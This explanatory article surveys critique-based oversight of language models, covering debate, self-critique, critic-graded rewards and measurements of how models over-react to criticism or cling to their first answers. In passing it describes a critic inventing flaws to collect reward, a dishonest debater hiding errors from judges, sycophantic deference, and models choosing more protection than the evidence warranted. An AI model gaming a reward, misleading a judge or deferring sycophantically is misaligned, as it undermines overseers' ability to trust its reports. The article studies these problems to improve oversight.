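# Over-reaction to criticism and attachment to first answers in critique-based AI oversight

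## What critique-based oversight is and how two biases can distort it

Critique-based oversight is a family of methods for checking the work of AI systems, mostly large language models. A model criticises an answer before anyone relies on it. Then either a model revises the answer in response, or a human or machine judge uses the criticism to decide whether the answer is right. Researchers developed these methods for work that people struggle to check unaided, such as long proofs and large programs. Developers use them both when training models and when running them. In mathematics, *Turing Agent* (2026) describes agents that increasingly work in repeated rounds of writing, criticising and revising a proof.

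Critique-based oversight depends on how a model responds to criticism. A language model can give an objection more weight than it deserves and abandon a right answer. It can also keep a wrong answer because the answer is its own. The same model can do both, depending on circumstances that have little to do with whether the objection is sound.

### Why criticism might help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. Some tasks are harder still because their answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. For these, they proposed training systems to point out flaws as well as give answers. An alleged flaw can also be hard to judge, so another system may have to point out what is wrong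 with the allegation, and so on.

Critique-based oversight relies on the hope that checking an answer takes less skill than producing it, and on the separate hope that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example, that verifying a software bug is easier than finding one. If that holds, the critic need not be cleverer than the system it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) takes the idea furthest, using a weak model only to suggest a useful direction for revision and leaving the full task to the stronger model.

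Neither hope always holds. On some questions a plausible answer is easier to produce than a proper check, and in those cases, according to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a larger or more varied set of judges does not restore trust. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest arguer can build a case containing an error that an honest opponent cannot efficiently locate. A critic helps by showing the judge a specific place to check, which it cannot do if it cannot find the error.

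### The roles, and an example

The *draft* is the first answer, before any criticism. A *critic* writes a *critique*, a statement that the draft is wrong or flawed. A *reviser* then rewrites the draft, and a *judge* decides whether an answer is right. One model may fill several of these roles, with a different prompt for each.

A critique may or may not include reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that merely assert disagreement ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") from messages that bring new information relevant to the question. A bare objection from a reliable critic is still some evidence that the answer is wrong, but it gives the reviser no argument or information to check.

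Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, include an example of a logical fallacy in their critic's instructions. A proof concludes from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. If A and B are a shop's income this year and last year, and C and D are its costs in the same two years, this means that profit must rise whenever income and costs both rise. But if income goes from 5 to 6 while costs go from 1 to 4, profit falls from 4 to 2. Anyone can check those figures in a few seconds, though the same person might miss the error in the middle of a ten-page proof.

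A different proof, with one sign changed, goes from A > B and C < D to A − C > B − D. This step is correct because C < D is the same as −C > −D, and inequalities that point the same way can be added. For example, if income goes up and costs go down, profit goes up.

Suppose a critic says "you cannot subtract one inequality from another" about two lines of algebra, one wrong and one right. The objection to the wrong line is fair, if incomplete, but in objecting to the right line the critic is misapplying a half-remembered rule. Because the wording is identical, a reviser can treat both cases properly only by rechecking the algebra.

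### Three places to put a critic

In *self-critique* a single model writes the draft, criticises it and revises it. Saunders and colleagues split this work into parts that a builder can examine separately: deciding whether an answer contains a flaw, stating the flaw, deciding whether that criticism is legitimate, and writing a new answer that addresses it. Huang and Yang's procedure for Olympiad problems has more steps. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. Then, under new instructions, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors, which break the chain of logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. An optional review removes mistaken criticisms from the report. The model then revises the solution and checks it again, and the procedure accepts a solution only after it passes five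 checks in a row. In the shop example, the report would list the subtraction as a critical error, and the reviser would have to find another route to the conclusion or give it up.

*Critique-and-revise training* uses the same steps to make training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model's response to a provocative request, asked the model to criticise the response according to a written principle, and then asked it to revise. They repeated this with principles drawn at random, then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the results. Each training example pairs the original request with the final revision and omits the critique. They targeted harmful content, but the same method can be applied to proofs. The model is then trained to produce the revised proof when given the problem, and the training example does not include the objection that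 led to the revision.

Critiques can also enter training as a score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the issues in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the grade as the reward for a model that writes proofs. They noticed that, in its own training, the critic could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low grade even if it invented the issues it listed. So they added a second critic to check whether the reported issues exist. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a proof-checking agent that similarly uses one agent to propose errors and another to validate them.

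The remaining arrangement gives the critique to a *judge* and leaves the draft unchanged. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human picks one winner, the agent who said the most that was true and useful. If the author defends the wrong line, an opponent can produce the figures 6, 5, 4 and 1, and the author has no reply. If the line is right and the opponent recites the rule about subtraction, the author can answer by rewriting the costs with minus signs and adding. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues called an empirical matter for any particular setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a simpler version, in which a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees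 with it, and a weaker model rules. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, which has no critic, so the judge hears only the answer's author. The ruling can serve as a training reward, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the trained model behaves.

### Confidence, calibration and the two biases

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. Researchers measure it using the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, or a percentage the model writes out. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

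Good calibration before a critique does not guarantee a sensible response to it. Say a model is 80% confident in one of two possible answers, and a critic that is right 70% of the time on such questions picks the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, brings the confidence down to about 63%. The model ought to be less sure and still keep its draft. (The sum assumes that the critic's mistakes are independent of the drafter's, which is doubtful when one model plays both parts.)

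Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, describe two departures from this standard. *Overweighting of opposing advice* means losing more confidence after disagreement than the adviser's reliability warrants, so the model in the example might fall to 30% and switch. *Choice-supportive bias* means becoming more confident in an answer after seeing that one chose it, without any new information about the question. The researchers separated the two effects by showing a model its earlier answer in some trials and hiding it in others.

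The overweighting of criticism overlaps with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the person or agent addressing it, whatever the evidence, and sycophancy may be part of the cause. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) uses the word for responses that drift towards a user's stated or apparent beliefs. But Kumaran and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model should overvalue agreement as well as dissent, whereas this overweighting applies only to dissent. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why a model would stick to its first answer.

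### What each bias does to each arrangement

Self-critique shows the damage most directly. Suppose the model has written the correct line about income and costs, and the critic objects that inequalities cannot be subtracted. A reviser that over-reacts deletes the valid step and may replace it with an invalid one. Now suppose the model has written the wrong line, and the critic gives the counterexample 6, 5, 4 and 1. A reviser attached to its own proof adds "since all quantities are positive" and keeps the conclusion, even though the figures in the counterexample are all positive too. Attachment can also act a step earlier, if the model, as critic, accepts its own line and the reviser receives no objection.

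Huang and Yang built in some protection against bad objections. They have the bug report reviewed, and they tell the solver to consider each item and, if it disagrees, to reword the solution to prevent the misunderstanding. This is sensible advice when the solution is correct, but a solver attached to a wrong solution can use the same permission to reword the error instead of fixing it, and catching the error then depends on the later checks.

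In training, the same two failures have longer-lasting effects. When the model abandons a correct line in a proof, the revision contains a mistake, and fine-tuning treats that revision as an improvement. A wrong line that the model keeps after critique enters the training data in tidier prose. The wording of the critique request also matters, because it can presume that the response has faults. Bai and colleagues asked the model to identify specific ways in which its last response was harmful, which was reasonable because they had chosen prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. If the equivalent request is made about a batch of mostly correct proofs, the model can comply on the correct ones only by inventing errors. Saunders and colleagues also forced their model to criticise perfect answers, but they kept a separate score for whether an answer deserved criticism.

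A judge overweights criticism when it accepts the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge that treats a critic's speech as a claim to verify from one that treats it as testimony to summarise. If the critic objects to a correct line of a proof by saying that inequalities cannot be subtracted, the verifying judge tries the algebra and upholds the line, while the summarising judge notes the objection and rules against the line. If the summarising judge's ruling is used as a reward, the model that wrote the proof learns to avoid a valid step.

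Attachment could also affect a judge, though less obviously, if the judge has already answered the question itself. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer, to guard against persuasive errors. A judge that does this and concludes that profit must rise may then resist the critic's counterexample. Committing first may still be worthwhile, depending on how large each effect is. Human judges have related biases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss automation bias, the assumption that a machine's solution is correct, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. A person who has seen the system's answer and knows that the system is usually right may accept a wrong line even though they did not write it.

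### Why the two biases do not cancel

Attachment to first answers raises a model's confidence in its draft, and over-reaction to criticism lowers it. The two biases could cancel out on average when both are at work, but often only one is. When the model can see its draft and nobody objects, nothing offsets the increase in confidence. When someone objects but the model cannot see the draft, or believes that another model wrote it, there may be nothing to offset the decrease.

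The two biases could cancel out in average confidence and still cause errors on individual answers, because neither depends on whether the objection is sound. If a reviser spoiled one correct proof for every wrong one it repaired, its accuracy would not change, so changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct need separate counts.

Which bias dominates depends a good deal on how the draft and the criticism are presented. The draft can be shown as the model's own earlier turn, attributed to someone else, or left out. Kim and Khashabi compare presenting a counterargument as a user's follow-up with presenting it beside the draft and asking the model to judge between them. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varies how much a model may write between receiving a challenge and giving its final answer. A designer may see these as formatting decisions, and none of them changes the mathematics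 of the proof.

A builder also can't solve the problem by telling the model to be firmer or more open-minded. Lee observes that a model that drops correct answers under pressure is unreliable, while one that never reconsiders can't recover from its own mistakes. Either instruction applies equally to the right line and the wrong one, so the model would keep both or give up both. The two lines differ only in their algebra, and a reviser can find that difference by testing the objection with numbers. The figures 6, 5, 4 and 1 disprove the wrong line, and no figures disprove the right one.

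## Measuring how a model weighs criticism against its first answer

A model revising its answer does not need to know how reliable the critic is if it can check the objection by calculation. Many questions can't be checked this way. If a model recalls that a town lies 25 degrees north and a critic says 17, the model can only weigh its own confidence against the critic's record. Those two numbers determine how much the model should adjust, so factual recall is a good way to measure over-reaction and attachment. Kumaran and colleagues used questions of this kind in a study released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The figures that follow are from the preprint.

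### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, the model picks one of two latitudes for a city. For Ban Pa Sak, the options are 16.8 and 25.3. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%, aiming for their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to answer about three in four questions correctly.

In the second turn, the model receives the question again with a message about another language model, the adviser. The message gives the adviser's accuracy on latitude questions and its answer to this one. The model may then change its own answer.

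The researchers showed Gemma 3 12B its draft or replaced the draft with "xx". They made the adviser's answer match the draft, contradict it, or also read "xx". They set the adviser's stated accuracy at values from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The model answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

The adviser was fictional, and its answer depended only on the experimental condition. "Opposing" advice was therefore right only when the draft was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time, even when the message gave the adviser's accuracy as 90%. The model had no information about this, so it is fair to judge it against the stated figure. But a changed answer in this experiment measures only how much weight the model gave the advice, not whether changing was a good idea.

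Nobody can hide a first answer from human subjects, who remember what they chose and how sure they were. A language model keeps no memory between prompts, so the researchers could record its confidence during the first turn and then run a second turn without showing it the first.

When the model's draft is hidden, its input contains only a question and someone else's answer, with no sign that anyone has contradicted it. If the model moves too far toward that answer, it is relying too much on advice and can't be reacting to criticism. The input contains an open disagreement only when the draft is visible.

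### Confidence and the ideal observer

Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from *token probabilities*. Just before the model writes "a" or "b", it has a raw score for each letter, called a logit. The researchers turned these scores into probabilities with the formula

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $\tau$ is a scaling factor, the temperature. Raw scores tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. With $\tau = 1$, two scores that differ by 5 would mean 99% confidence. Using 40,000 separate questions, the researchers found that $\tau = 3.3$ made Gemma 3 12B's confidence match its accuracy best, and at that setting the same two scores mean 82%. The match was decent but not exact: confidence and accuracy still differed by 0.09 on average.

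They then followed the model's confidence in its *first* choice through the second turn, whether or not it still preferred that choice, and compared it with the *ideal observer*, a calculation by Bayes' rule. If the model starts with confidence $c$ and an adviser of accuracy $r$ picks the other option, the ideal final confidence in the draft is

$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)r}$$

The numerator is the chance that the draft is right and the adviser wrong, and the denominator adds the chance that the draft is wrong and the adviser right. In the earlier example, $c = 0.80$ and $r = 0.70$, which gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If the same adviser had agreed with the draft, confidence should have risen to 0.90.

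Even an ideal observer changes its confidence more after disagreement (0.17) than after agreement (0.10), so a large drop under criticism does not prove bias. The *overweighting ratio* is the observed change divided by the ideal change. A ratio of 1 is correct, and a higher ratio means the model changed its confidence too much. For two-way questions, the formula also implies that an observer should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's own confidence.

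Describing a real critic's reliability takes two numbers instead of one, because a critic may be good at catching errors and still object to many correct answers. After an objection, the model should multiply the odds that its draft is right by the false alarm rate (the share of correct drafts the critic objects to) divided by the share of wrong drafts the critic objects to. Suppose a critic objects to 40% of correct drafts and 80% of wrong ones. Its objection halves the odds, so a model that was 80% confident should drop to 67%. In the latitude experiment, the two rates are $1-r$ and $r$.

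*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also treats Bayes' rule as a standard for whether a change of belief is warranted, not as a description of what models do. It points out that the quantities in the formula are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. Someone running a fixed critic, however, can use answers they have already marked to measure how often it objects to correct answers and how often it objects to incorrect ones.

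### What Gemma 3 12B did

When the advice opposed its draft, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the draft hidden and 39.2% with it shown. With the draft shown and no opposing advice, it never changed its answer. Some switching with the draft hidden is noise from sampling and the altered prompt, and the reported averages imply that this noise accounts for about 12%.

With the draft hidden, the model's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and rose 1.095 times as far as it should have, nearly the right amount, after agreeing advice. Showing the draft raised confidence by about 0.21 without adding any information about the question, an effect called choice-supportive bias. After the researchers subtracted this boost, the model still over-reacted to opposing advice with the draft shown, by a ratio of 2.0.

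Kumaran and colleagues report the average gap between observed and ideal confidence in the draft for three models, shown in the table. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Advice | Draft | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
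| Agreeing | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The first row shows that the second turn did not by itself disturb Gemma 3 12B's confidence. It did disturb GPT-4o's.

Switching was also abrupt. When the draft was hidden and the advice opposed it, the model nearly always gave up answers below a certain confidence level and mostly kept those above it. The confidence level at which it switched half the time was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. By the rule above, those levels should have been 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, yet the model still tended to drop answers in which it had 75% confidence when that adviser disagreed.

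### Why the two errors can nearly cancel

If the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should ideally drop by 0.17, to 0.63. With the draft hidden, the drop is 2.58 times as large, which takes confidence down to 0.37 and makes the model switch when it should have stayed. A drop that large would be right for an adviser with 87% accuracy. With the draft shown, the drop is 2.0 times the ideal, but a boost of 0.21 nearly cancels the excess, so confidence ends at about 0.67, close to the ideal.

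This example uses average ratios for illustration, and it is easy to see how far the luck extends. Write $d$ for the ideal drop, $k$ for the overweighting ratio and $b$ for the boost. Final confidence is then too high by

$$b - (k-1)d$$

With $k = 2$ and $b = 0.21$, the error disappears only when the ideal drop is 0.21. Against a 60% adviser, the model should drop by 0.07, from 0.80 to 0.73, but it ends up at 0.87, which is 0.14 too high. Against a 90% adviser, it should drop by 0.49, to 0.31, but it falls almost to zero. If these averages held everywhere, a model that can see its draft would keep too much confidence in it against weak critics and too little against strong ones. *BASIL* (2025), which also measures models against Bayes' rule, describes how sycophancy can similarly bring a model closer to the right answer when it would otherwise update too little. The paper treats this as one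 distortion offsetting another, not as better reasoning.

The averages don't apply at every level of adviser accuracy, though. Confidence that starts at 0.80 can fall by at most 0.80, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.6 against a 90% adviser or 1 against a 100% adviser. At 50%, the ideal drop is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The mean of 2.58 across these levels probably comes mostly from the weaker advisers. Anyone who repeats the measurement should report the ratio separately for each level of accuracy, or compare changes in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which have no floor or ceiling.

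### Three controls on the attachment to first answers

A model that sticks to a visible draft might just be copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that the model always gets right, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its draft with the wrong answer. Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time. So it does reread the question, but it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors.

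Another possibility is that anything written in the prompt outweighs what a model has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the model could read the facts as well as the draft. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the draft was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown. The bias clearly persisted, though the preprint is inconsistent about whether it was smaller than with real cities. The main text reports no significant difference, while a figure caption reports a significantly lower bias.

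In the third control, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible draft came from another language model of similar size. The attachment disappeared: the model changed the answer 31.3% of the time with the draft hidden and 33.2% with it shown. They conclude that the model is attached to an answer because it is its own. However, they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which they had not said about the model's own draft, so the control changed slightly more than the draft's stated source. Other work also supports their conclusion, including *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that models were more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

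Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. That would count the evidence twice, since the model's confidence already reflects it.

### Whether sycophancy explains the pattern

Kumaran and colleagues accept that the over-reaction may be caused by training that rewards a model for pleasing people, which could make it defer too readily. They give three reasons why such sycophancy can't fully explain the models' behavior: the models gave too much weight to disagreement but not to agreement, their switching depended on how confident they had been, and seeing their own answer made them less likely to change it.

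The first reason holds for Gemma 3 12B but is weaker than it looks in general. Part of the asymmetry comes from the probability scale. If a model treated every adviser who is right 70% of the time as if they were right 87% of the time, it would over-react to opposing advice by a factor of 2.58 but to agreeing advice by a factor of only 1.6, because confidence that starts at 0.80 has little room to rise. GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice also fell by 0.154 when the draft was hidden and it received no advice, and it changed 35.2% of its answers. Subtracting that drift in confidence leaves GPT-4o with errors of −0.158 for opposing advice and +0.139 for agreeing advice, which are close to symmetrical. The same subtraction leaves Gemma 3 12B clearly lopsided, at −0.301 and +0.050. The correction is rough because the effects of drift and advice may not simply add up, but on these figures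 I would not rule out ordinary sycophancy in GPT-4o.

The second reason also leaves room for sycophancy, because a push of constant size would change weakly held answers more easily than firmly held ones, producing the same dependence on confidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small reasoning models four-option questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and replaced the professor with a friend or a dog in other versions. On average, a hint from a given source added about the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer, whatever that answer's probability before the hint.

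The third reason is much harder to dismiss. Showing the draft still raised confidence by 0.21 when there was no advice, and so nobody to please. The attachment therefore needs its own explanation, whatever causes the over-reaction.

### The other models in the study

Gemma 3 27B behaved much like the smaller Gemma 3 model, but its ratio for opposing advice was higher (3.40). It changed its answer under opposing advice 73.8% of the time when the draft was hidden and 39.2% when it was shown. The earlier rows of the table suggest that its score of 0.007 in the last row results from two errors of similar size cancelling out, not from near-perfect judgement.

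The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o, so the researchers moved the wrong option closer to the right one. Its ratio was 2.44. When given opposing advice, it changed its answer 87.9% of the time with its first answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence when there was no opposing advice, but made it only slightly less likely to change its answer when there was. A builder therefore could not have relied on attachment to the first answer to offset this model's over-reaction to criticism.

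The evidence on the remaining two models is thinner. Under opposing advice, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 81.8% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 36.2% of the time when it was visible, so reasoning at length did not remove the effect of seeing the first answer. But the model answered only 150 questions per condition, and nobody could calculate a ratio because OpenAI did not make its token probabilities available. DeepSeek 7B, a small chat model, could not follow the advice at all. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so a ratio would have been meaningless.

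### What changes when a model states its confidence in words

Many developers can't see token probabilities and have to ask the model how sure it is. In the later single-author study, Kumaran tested what this stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran scored token probabilities and stated confidence by how often they ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, confidence stated in words between 0.53 and 0.65, and confidence stated as a number between 0.51 and 0.68.

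If a model states higher confidence when it sees its draft, as in choice-supportive bias, it may only be more willing to stand by the answer, without judging it more likely to be right. Bayes' rule applies to estimates of whether an answer is right, but not to willingness to stand by it.

Models' stated confidence is also badly calibrated, which can make a correct update look like over-reaction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across eleven models. Suppose a model's stated confidence falls from 88% to 62% after an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The ideal update from 88% is to 76%, so the model appears to have over-reacted by a factor of more than two, dropping 26 points instead of 12. But if we start from its true accuracy of 79%, the ideal update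 is to 62%. The paper found the most overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, so this error in measurement would be worst on hard questions, where people most want a critic.

Measuring over-reaction also requires asking for the model's confidence in its *draft* both before and after the criticism. If the second rating refers to the second answer instead, it can hide a change of mind. On a two-way question, a model that goes from 80% for option a to 80% for option b has reversed its belief without changing its reported confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that repeated assertions could make a model abandon a correct answer while its average reported confidence moved by no more than 0.079. Because the second rating referred to the second answer, that small change doesn't show that the model's confidence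 in its first answer held steady.

Different measures of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, applied several to the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy was flat or rising. The probability it assigned to the words in its answer often rose on the same turns. The probability it gave to its answer being true hardly moved unless the user suggested a wrong alternative.

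Token probabilities are less useful for reasoning models, because the preceding text has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes its final letter. Guo and colleagues instead ran each prompt 200 or 500 times and counted the answers. This takes a lot of compute, but it needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't rely on the model's self-reports.

### Bare answers, more options and newer models

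The adviser in the latitude experiment gave an answer and a track record but no reasons, and a good model might respond quite differently to a critique that includes an argument. Kumaran and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions, though not only about latitudes. A statistical model of Gemma 3 12B's behaviour, fitted to four-option trivia, also predicted its behaviour on four-option school mathematics. This is evidence that the same three influences (prior confidence, advice and a visible draft) operate in both domains, but not that they operate when a model writes a proof or a program.

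When a question has only two possible answers, telling a model it is wrong also tells it the right answer. Tran separated the objection from the answer by using questions with short free-form answers. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them toward any particular alternative. The large shifts in the latitude experiment are therefore responses to a proposed alternative, and a critic that only objects may fix fewer errors for the same amount of disruption.

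The newest of the five models date from 2025. Later studies test related abilities and do not repeat the two-turn design, but one also found that models respond to an uninformative adviser. Guo and colleagues told small Qwen and Gemma models that a predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is chance, and the models still moved towards its answer. They did so even when the stated accuracy was zero, which should have moved them away from that answer, though they correctly handled the plain statement "the answer is not (X)".

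Researchers agree less about how the over-reaction works. An ideal observer adds the adviser's evidence, in log-odds, to its earlier belief, which keeps its full weight of 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models discount their earlier belief once outside evidence arrives, giving it a weight of between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Guo and colleagues estimated this weight at 0.9 to 1.1 and attributed the over-reaction to excess weight on the hint. The two studies used different tasks, models and sources of advice, so both results may be right.

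The difference matters to builders because discounting an earlier belief does the most harm to the answers a model had most reason to keep. With the same 70% adviser, a model that gives its earlier belief a weight of 0.4 falls from 0.80 to 0.43, while a model that keeps its belief but counts the advice twice falls to 0.42. Those results are too close to tell the models apart. Starting from 0.95, where the ideal is 0.89, the first model falls to 0.58 and the second to 0.78. A test therefore has to cover a wide range of starting confidence to detect discounting.

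At least one recent model handles an unreliable partner very well. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner, with all costs and probabilities stated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, compared with 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, which both tended to choose more protection than the evidence justified. These results suggest that not every strong model in 2026 over-reacts as Gemma 3 did. They don't measure attachment to first answers, because the scenarios don't give the model a draft of its own to defend.

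A model can understand an expert's stated accuracy and still fail to use it when deciding whether to consult the expert. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a question or consult an expert of stated accuracy. When consulting carried no score penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In a separate test, nearly all the models read the stated accuracy correctly every time, but when given the accuracies and score penalties, they picked the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials.

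Putting the finished calculation in the prompt helped with the purely numerical choices, but when You and colleagues added a table of expected scores to real questions, the models' own answers usually got worse. In a further task, they kept the model's answer and the expert's answer fixed and had a simple rule, rather than the model, choose between them. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's average accuracy did just as well as one that used its confidence on each question. The same method could be used with a critic that proposes a rival answer, if someone has measured how often the drafter and the critic are right.

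## Counting the answers a critique repairs and the answers it spoils

The latitude experiment can't show whether criticism improves a pipeline's answers. Finding out requires marking every draft and revision against a known answer and counting four outcomes. A correct draft can stay correct or become wrong (a harmful flip), and a wrong draft can stay wrong or become correct (a useful flip).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, turned this count into a formula. Write $p$ for the accuracy of the drafts, $k$ for the keep rate (the share of correct drafts still correct after revision) and $r$ for the repair rate (the share of wrong drafts that become correct). Then

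$$\text{accuracy after revision} = pk + (1-p)r$$

This is exact for any set of marked answers, because every correct revision started as either a correct draft or a wrong one. Yang and colleagues call $k$ the Confidence Level and $r$ the Critique Score. These names can mislead, because neither rate involves a stated confidence or a written critique. In their main experiments, they asked the model the question again.

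Subtracting $p$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-p)r - p(1-k)$, and revision helps when this is positive:

$$\frac{r}{1-k} > \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad p < \frac{r}{1-k+r}$$

With a keep rate of 0.9 and a repair rate of 0.3, accuracy stays the same after critique if the draft accuracy is 0.75. A model that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.60. One that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.78, because out of every 100 drafts it spoils 8 of the 80 correct ones and repairs only 6 of the 20 wrong ones.

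Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) works through a 2024 result from Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 school arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Only nine of the first answers were wrong, and the model could have repaired anywhere from none to all of them, which means it spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers.

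### Why the same step can help a weak model and harm a strong one

A critique step improves accuracy only if the ratio of its repair rate to its harm rate exceeds the odds that a draft is correct. As Reitich points out, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the harm rate when drafts are 75% accurate, and more than 19 times when they are 95% accurate. At 95%, a step that spoils more than one in 19 correct drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

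On the same kind of arithmetic problems, Yang and colleagues found that a second attempt raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its correct answers (96.8% against 91.7%). But it had about 15 correct first answers for every wrong one, so it needed to repair 47% of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling, and it repaired 24%. Llama3-8B-Instruct needed to repair only 20% and repaired 45%.

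Part of that gap in repair rates may come from the errors themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. It reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which a second look can catch, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. If that holds generally, a stronger model faces a higher break-even requirement, and its errors are also harder to repair.

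Prompts that lead a model to repair more wrong answers mostly also lead it to spoil more correct ones. When Yang and colleagues repeated the question to Llama3-8B-Instruct, it kept 90.9% of its correct answers and repaired 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three sets of questions. It kept 96.2% and repaired 14.6% with a prompt that encouraged confidence, and kept 67.8% and repaired 48.7% with a prompt that told it to look for errors. These averages put break-even, the initial accuracy above which a prompt spoils more answers than it repairs, at about 76%, 79% and 60% respectively. The prompt to look for errors repaired the largest share of wrong answers, but at these rates it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 60%.

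### Repeated rounds

Many pipelines criticise and revise several times. If the two rates stay the same from round to round, the formula can be applied to its own output, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, did. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = L + (k-r)^t\,(p_0 - L), \qquad L = \frac{r}{1-k+r}$$

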